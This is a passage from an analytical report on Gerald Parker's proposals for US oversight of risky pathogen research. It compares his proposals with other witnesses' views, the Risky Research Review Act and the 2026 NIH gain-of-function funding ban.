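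Parker wants research budgets to have a separate line for safety, so that biosafety officers no longer compete for overhead. He says Congress could fund it by moving existing money. This would not increase the federal budget, but it would leave less for experiments. He also wants a national program of biosafety research, because he thinks some current precautions burden scientists and provide only "a false sense of security."

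Local, state or federal health authorities would hear about a PEPP project before it began, and about any accident or near miss afterwards. They could then watch for unusual illness nearby. A doctor who saw a laboratory worker with a fever, for instance, would know which infection to test for.

The public would have learned less under the DURC-PEPP policy, because people would have had to wait for its annual report, and the work might have started by then. Parker wants people to be able to learn about proposed and ongoing experiments, though he accepts that officials may have to withhold details to protect national security or commercial secrets. But he doesn't say how far in advance people should hear about an experiment, how much officials should tell them, or what would happen if they objected, so his proposal might inform the public earlier without giving them any real influence.

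### From a study to a new authority

In October 2023, Parker asked Congress to have the administration commission an "analysis of alternatives," a study of ways to make oversight independent. The options included a new federal authority and a unit within an existing independent regulator. He already considered independent oversight overdue, but he warned against carelessly creating another bureaucracy and wanted the study to test whether the idea was feasible.

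Parker's opinion of independent oversight had changed little by July 2024, but he no longer asked for a study first. His written recommendation to the Senate was to "establish a new, independent authority," though he still said Congress would need to think carefully about its design. He was speaking to a committee whose senior Republican, Rand Paul, had introduced a bill for an independent review board the day before.

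Parker would give the authority a wide range of work. It would:

- set standards for identifying DURC and PEPP research, and check that institutions follow them;
- review such projects across the government and in privately funded laboratories;
- advise scientists who are unsure about the rules, and protect them legally if they follow a set process;
- tell Congress and the public what high-risk research is taking place;
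- run the laboratory register, the accident-reporting system, training and biosafety research;
- plan how the country uses and maintains its high-containment laboratories.

He suggests that Congress also consider letting it direct the Federal Select Agent Program.

Parker's model is the United Kingdom, where the department that oversees biosafety neither funds life-science research nor manages laboratories. British institutions also have a single place to go for expert advice. In 2023 he named Canada as another country with a better system. He believes both systems are more effective because they reduce conflicts of interest, but he doesn't compare accident rates or review times. The British example therefore shows that a country can separate oversight from funding, but not how much safer that makes its laboratories.

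Parker argues that the United States can afford such an authority. By his figures, the Federal Select Agent Program cost $26.5 million in 2016, less than 0.6 percent of the $4.7 billion that NIH's infectious-disease institute received for research that year. An authority ten times as expensive would still cost less than 6 percent of that amount.

The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it is not an estimate of the new authority's budget. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates a fixed list of agents at a few hundred institutions. The new authority would also review private research, run a reporting system and fund studies. The $26.5 million covers government spending, so it presumably leaves out what laboratories spent on complying.

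### Confining the riskiest work to one laboratory

In 2023, Parker also suggested that Congress and the administration consider restricting enhanced-pathogen research to the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center. The government built this laboratory to assess biological threats, and Parker says such assessments use experimental methods equivalent to those of enhanced-pathogen research. Moving the work there would leave fewer places where a serious accident could happen. It would also spare universities the cost of extra oversight and the liability if something went wrong.

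A single site would be easier to inspect and staff properly, but a dangerous experiment would still be dangerous there. Outside scientists would have less access to the work, and a laboratory that studies biological threats may have to keep more secrets than a university. That could conflict with the openness Parker wants. His 2024 recommendations do not include a single site.

### Would a new authority slow science down?

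Wolinetz told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs at the 2024 hearing that if the government makes it too hard to study pathogens and publish the results, the country will be less prepared for the next outbreak. Rigid rules may also fail to keep up with new threats. The Congressional Research Service reports that some critics think higher costs could drive research to countries with weaker oversight. That would be especially bad by Parker's standards, because he already worries more about foreign laboratories than American ones.

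*Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, a set of responses published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in winter 2026, after Parker's testimony, discusses a similar proposal for a national biosafety and biosecurity agency. A former adviser to a congressional commission on biotechnology supported the proposal and said that no part of the government is a natural place for oversight. Another contributor warned that "overly cumbersome barriers" could leave the United States less ready for a pandemic. A third feared that biosecurity rules would change with each president, which is a risk for any new authority led by political appointees.

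Parker says strict oversight would apply only to a very small group of experiments and would not affect the vast majority of university research. In his view, a single authority would replace conflicting instructions with consistent ones and give scientists somewhere to ask for help. He also argues that a serious accident would do far more damage to science than careful regulation, because the public might turn against all pathogen research. In 2023 he said he was confident the government could tighten the rules without slowing innovation or the development of vaccines and drugs.

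This is a good answer to the claim that any new body must add to scientists' regulatory burden. Scientists already deal with several overlapping sets of rules, and one competent regulator could be easier to work with. But the burden would shrink only if Congress removed or merged old rules when it created the authority. Parker says he wants to consolidate the rules, yet he also proposes a new register, new reports and reviews for laboratories that currently have none.

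His point about the small number of experiments is weaker than it first appears, because someone has to check many ordinary projects to find the few dangerous ones. At the workshop described by Gillum and colleagues, one participant feared that unclear wording could draw in routine work with *E. coli*, and others asked whether all the paperwork would make anyone safer. Parker is confident, but he has no estimates of how many projects the authority would screen, how long it would take or how many staff it would need. The study he requested in 2023 could have produced those estimates before Congress had to decide.

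## Where does Parker stand in the debate since COVID-19, and what became of his proposals?

Parker does not claim to know where COVID-19 came from, and he thinks the government should tighten oversight whatever the answer. At the 2024 Senate hearing, he was closer to the critics of enhanced-pathogen research on its benefits but to its defenders on how to regulate it. Since then, the government has banned federal funding for work that he wanted reviewers to judge case by case, but it has not given oversight to the independent authority he asked for.

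### Two plausible origins

In *Attribution for Natural and Unnatural Emerging Infectious Diseases of Unknown Origin*, Parker (2023) told a House subcommittee that natural spread from animals and escape during research were both plausible origins of the virus, and that nobody had conclusive evidence for either.

He described the evidence a few weeks later in his interview with Texas A&M Today. The best argument for a natural origin is that most outbreaks start that way. But nobody had found an animal that carried the virus from bats to people, and the bats known to harbor related viruses live more than a thousand miles from Wuhan. The argument for a research accident is that laboratories in Wuhan had been putting the spike proteins of some coronaviruses onto others to see how well the new viruses infected cells. Parker thought the goals of this work seemed worthy, but he said scientists did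 some of it at "inappropriately low biosafety levels," which made it unnecessarily dangerous even if it didn't cause the pandemic.

Parker considered it significant that three years of searching had not found the missing animal. His own account of the first SARS virus gives some reason for caution. Investigators traced that virus to palm civets within six months, but by then Chinese scientists were working closely with the World Health Organization (WHO). With COVID-19, Parker says, the Chinese authorities imposed gag orders on scientists as early as January 2020. When China hosted a joint study with the WHO a year later, the agreed terms did not allow the team to investigate a laboratory origin. Such obstruction could hide an infected animal as easily as a laboratory accident, so the missing evidence does not clearly favor either explanation.

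He also gave the subcommittee examples of outbreaks whose causes stayed hidden for years. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared in the early 1950s reappeared near the Chinese-Soviet border, apparently almost unchanged. Both countries denied that their laboratories had it. Western governments let the matter drop, partly because they needed Soviet and Chinese help to track influenza. According to Parker, most scholars now think the strain came from vaccine trials. In 1979 an accident at a Soviet weapons facility caused an anthrax epidemic that killed at least 66 people, and for more than a decade Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

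American laboratory scientists were defensive too when the FBI investigated the anthrax letters of 2001, denying that the spores were theirs until genetic evidence pointed to USAMRIID, the institute Parker had commanded. He later argued for money to build the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, which helps to trace such attacks, and became its first director. He has suggested confining enhanced-pathogen research to that laboratory.

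Parker wants Congress and the administration to set up a nonpartisan commission on COVID-19's origin, like the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. He admits that it might not find a definite answer. For future outbreaks, he proposed an international task force, free of conflicts of interest, whose findings others could verify. But he expected the negotiations to be difficult, and a task force could do little in a country that refused it entry.

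### Why he would not wait for an answer

Parker told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic in October 2023 that "inaction really is not an option." He repeated the point in 2024, saying that the country already knew enough to strengthen safety in laboratories and wherever people and animals come into contact. Senator Rand Paul, who believes that a laboratory leak caused the pandemic, similarly argued at the 2024 hearing that the mere possibility of a leak should be enough to prompt action.

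This is reasonable, because people take precautions against accidents that have not happened yet. The origin still matters, because if research caused COVID-19, even very burdensome restrictions would be easy to justify. But Parker's case does not depend on research having caused COVID-19. If scholars are right about the 1977 influenza, a research accident has already started one global epidemic, although a much milder one than COVID-19.

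### Parker among the witnesses of 2024

Four witnesses testified before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in July 2024. None of them defended the existing oversight system as good enough. They disagreed mainly about what to do when nobody can tell in advance whether an experiment will be useful.

Carrie Wolinetz, the former NIH official, thought this uncertainty was a normal part of science. Viruses are already evolving in nature, she said, and people who focus on the danger of an experiment can forget the danger of not doing it. She also described a possible benefit that Parker had not discussed. To test a drug or vaccine in animals, scientists may first have to alter a virus so that it causes a humanlike disease in the animals, and they cannot always predict what else the alteration will do. A rule against making viruses more harmful could therefore apply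 to work that leads directly to treatments.

Robert Redfield, who directed the CDC from 2018 to 2021, wanted a moratorium on gain-of-function research until the country had debated its value. He said he might have supported the research twenty years earlier to get a head start on vaccines. He no longer saw much advantage in it, because developers can now respond to a new virus in weeks or months. He also believed that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, whereas Parker considers that only a possibility.

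Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked for an independent board to decide which laboratories could work with which agents, whether the benefits of an experiment exceeded its risks, and when publishing a result would endanger national security. Members of the public would sit on it alongside scientists and security specialists. Esvelt also worried about who can buy the genetic material of dangerous viruses. With the FBI's approval, his team had ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped the order. Parker's written recommendations likewise asked Congress to require companies to screen DNA orders.

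Esvelt remarked that the NSABB's chair answers to the department whose research he reviews. The remark was about Parker's own job, but it supports Parker's argument, because better advice will not fix the problem if even a respected chair cannot make officials listen.

| | Who would decide? | What would stop? | View of the 2024 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker | An independent authority | Enhanced-pathogen work without a compelling benefit, or with a safer alternative | A step forward that needs money and the force of law |
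| Wolinetz | Institutions and funding agencies, perhaps with independent review earlier on | Work whose risks outweigh its benefits | Strong support |
| Redfield | An independent board that gives weight to national security | All gain-of-function research, until a public debate settles its value | Some improvement, but too passive |
| Esvelt | An independent board that includes the public | Work that the board judges too dangerous | Leaves too much private research uncovered |
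| Paul's bill | An independent board of experts from outside government | Federal funding for proposals the board rejects | Well intentioned, but probably not enough (Paul's own view) |

Parker agreed with Redfield that the research had done little to prepare the country for pandemics. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked how to get ready for the next outbreak, Parker recommended tracking diseases in people and animals, developing vaccine candidates and building the capacity to manufacture them. He said none of that necessarily required creating pandemic-capable viruses. But he did not call for a moratorium at the hearing, and a well-justified experiment could go ahead under his tests for risky research. In 2023 he had also warned the House against restricting funding for biomedical research in general while the United States was competing with other countries in biotechnology.

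Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had already taken a harder line than Parker. In August 2022 he testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee at the first congressional hearing on gain-of-function research since the pandemic began. He said the dangerous kind of gain-of-function research had no practical civilian use, and he wanted an independent agency to oversee it, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees nuclear materials. The authority Parker proposes would be similar, but he allows that some of the research might be worth doing.

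The Congressional Research Service lists options for Congress that include independent federal review, limits on where the research takes place, safer alternatives, more biosafety research and a policy that aligns oversight across agencies. Parker has supported or suggested all of these. He has not requested a ban on federal funding, which is also on the list.

### Senator Paul's bill

The Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board within the executive branch, made up of scientists and national security experts from outside government. Federal agencies could not fund high-risk life sciences research without the board's approval. Paul told the 2024 hearing that the people who judge the danger of research should not be giving out or receiving money for it. He also said that the bill did not ban anything, and guessed that the board might review 20 or 100 projects a year, out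 of tens of thousands.

Parker gave no opinion of the bill at the hearing. The bill shares his main principle, that oversight should be separate from funding. It is stronger in one respect than much of what he described, because its board could block a grant. But it is also narrower, because Paul's board would cover only federal funding, while the authority Parker proposed would also oversee private research and laboratory safety in general.

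Some of the bill's critics wanted better oversight themselves. Gregory Koblentz had called for an independent agency in 2023, but he, Gillum and Moritz warned that the original bill "threatens to cast a shadow over the future of life sciences research." In *A Risky Review of Research* (2024), they welcomed some changes in the revised bill but concluded that its faults outweighed its merits. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which had endorsed the 2023 NSABB report written under Parker, complained that the bill's definitions of basic terms, including "gain of function research" and "potential pandemic pathogen," were unclear and inconsistent.

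These objections matter because a board that must approve projects in advance can delay every project it reviews. Paul's estimate of 20 to 100 reviews is plausible only if the definitions are narrow and scientists can apply them without asking the board first.

The Senate committee approved the revised bill 8 to 1 in September 2024, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. Paul tried again in 2025, this time with the Democrat Gary Peters, who had chaired the 2024 hearing. The Office of Senator Rand Paul's *Dr. Rand Paul's Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025) announced that the committee had passed the new version on July 30. In September the committee sent the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) to the full Senate, where it joined the calendar of bills awaiting action. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in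 January 2027.

### Parker's months in the White House

In early 2025 Parker became senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response at the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Some outlets, including CBS News, described him as head of the White House pandemic office, which is a separate body. He resigned that July. More than a year later, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged President Trump to restore biodefense capacity at the White House, which suggests nobody had fully rebuilt it after Parker left.

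Trump signed Executive Order 14292 in May 2025, while Parker held the post. Parker may have worked on it, but the timing alone does not show that he did. The order directed NIH and other agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to stop paying for such work in China and other countries of concern. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the DURC-PEPP policy and called for a plan to cover research that is not federally funded.

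The order's definition was broad, covering any work that made a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread, if the work could have significant consequences for society. Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The disease is serious, but work on it is a poor example of what Parker means by enhanced-pathogen research, which could start a sudden pandemic.

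### The funding ban of July 2026

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced the replacement policy on July 28, 2026, almost fifteen months after the order, and called it the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026), a commentary that welcomed the ban, quotes him promising "independent, top-down assessments" of projects that might make biological agents more harmful.

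The policy prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of research. According to Huxiu, these include work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system, and work that re-creates extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. The ban also covers "mirror life," hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Scientists who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years.

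A new government board will review proposals that might fall under the ban, so a funding agency will no longer be the only judge of its own projects. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, explains that the funding agencies will set up the board and receive its recommendations. That makes the board less independent than Bhattacharya's phrase suggests.

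Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University who has long argued for tighter control, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict because so much about its application was uncertain. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but scientists may find it hard to know in advance whether an experiment is exempt.

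Parker had seen a similar problem with the 2017 framework, where he thought the lack of detailed guidelines might help explain why officials referred so few projects. The 2026 policy is 12 pages long, and agencies had 120 days to produce the guidance. The DURC-PEPP policy was three times as long and came with a guide, but still confused some of the people who had to apply it. CIDRAP reported that the 2026 policy would take effect in mid-November 2026, so it is too early to judge how well it works.

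### How the new rules compare with what Parker asked for

Parker made his detailed proposals in 2023 and 2024, before he joined the White House. They show where the new rules match what he wanted then, but not what he thinks of the rules now.

| What Parker wanted | What the 2026 policy does |
|---|---|
| Allow enhanced-pathogen research only with a compelling benefit and no safer alternative | Bans federal funding for seven kinds of research |
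| An independent authority, created by Congress | Sets up a board that advises the funding agencies |
| Attention to what an altered organism could do, whatever the starting pathogen | Appears to cover all pathogens |
| Oversight of privately funded research | Leaves this to a working group and possible new laws |
| Penalties that agencies are willing to use | Allows a five-year funding ban |
| US safety standards for US-funded work abroad | Bars funding in countries such as China and requires checks on foreign laboratories elsewhere |

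The closest matches are on scope, penalties and foreign research. Parker complained for years that agencies rarely punished anyone. A five-year ban would end many scientists' careers, but it is unclear whether agencies will use it. He had also welcomed a rule in the 2024 policy's guidance against funding DURC or PEPP research in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran. At the 2023 House hearing, however, he declined to name countries that the United States should exclude, and said funding agencies should check whether a foreign laboratory had the staff, money and ethical standards to work safely.

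The biggest difference is that the 2026 policy bans whole categories of work, on the ground that the possible benefits clearly do not outweigh the risks. Under Parker's conditions, a scientist could try to show that an experiment was important enough to justify its risks. The ban solves a problem that Parker never did, because reviewers do not need an agreed standard for weighing the benefits of banned work. But they still have to decide which experiments belong in the banned categories, which are broad enough to include research that Parker would not have restricted.

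ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect, prevent and treat disease. Parker would partly disagree, because he thinks some experiments are too dangerous for any laboratory unless the benefit is exceptional. But he also wanted funding to accompany the rules.

The ban also does not cover experiments that companies or foundations fund themselves. CIDRAP reports that a working group will consider what to do about private research. Broad powers over it would require a new law. Until then, a dangerous experiment that lost its federal grant could continue with private money and less supervision.

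Parker asked Congress in 2024 to put the DURC-PEPP policy into law and to create an authority that could enforce it. Congress did neither before Trump's order replaced the policy. A later president could discard the 2026 ban in the same way.
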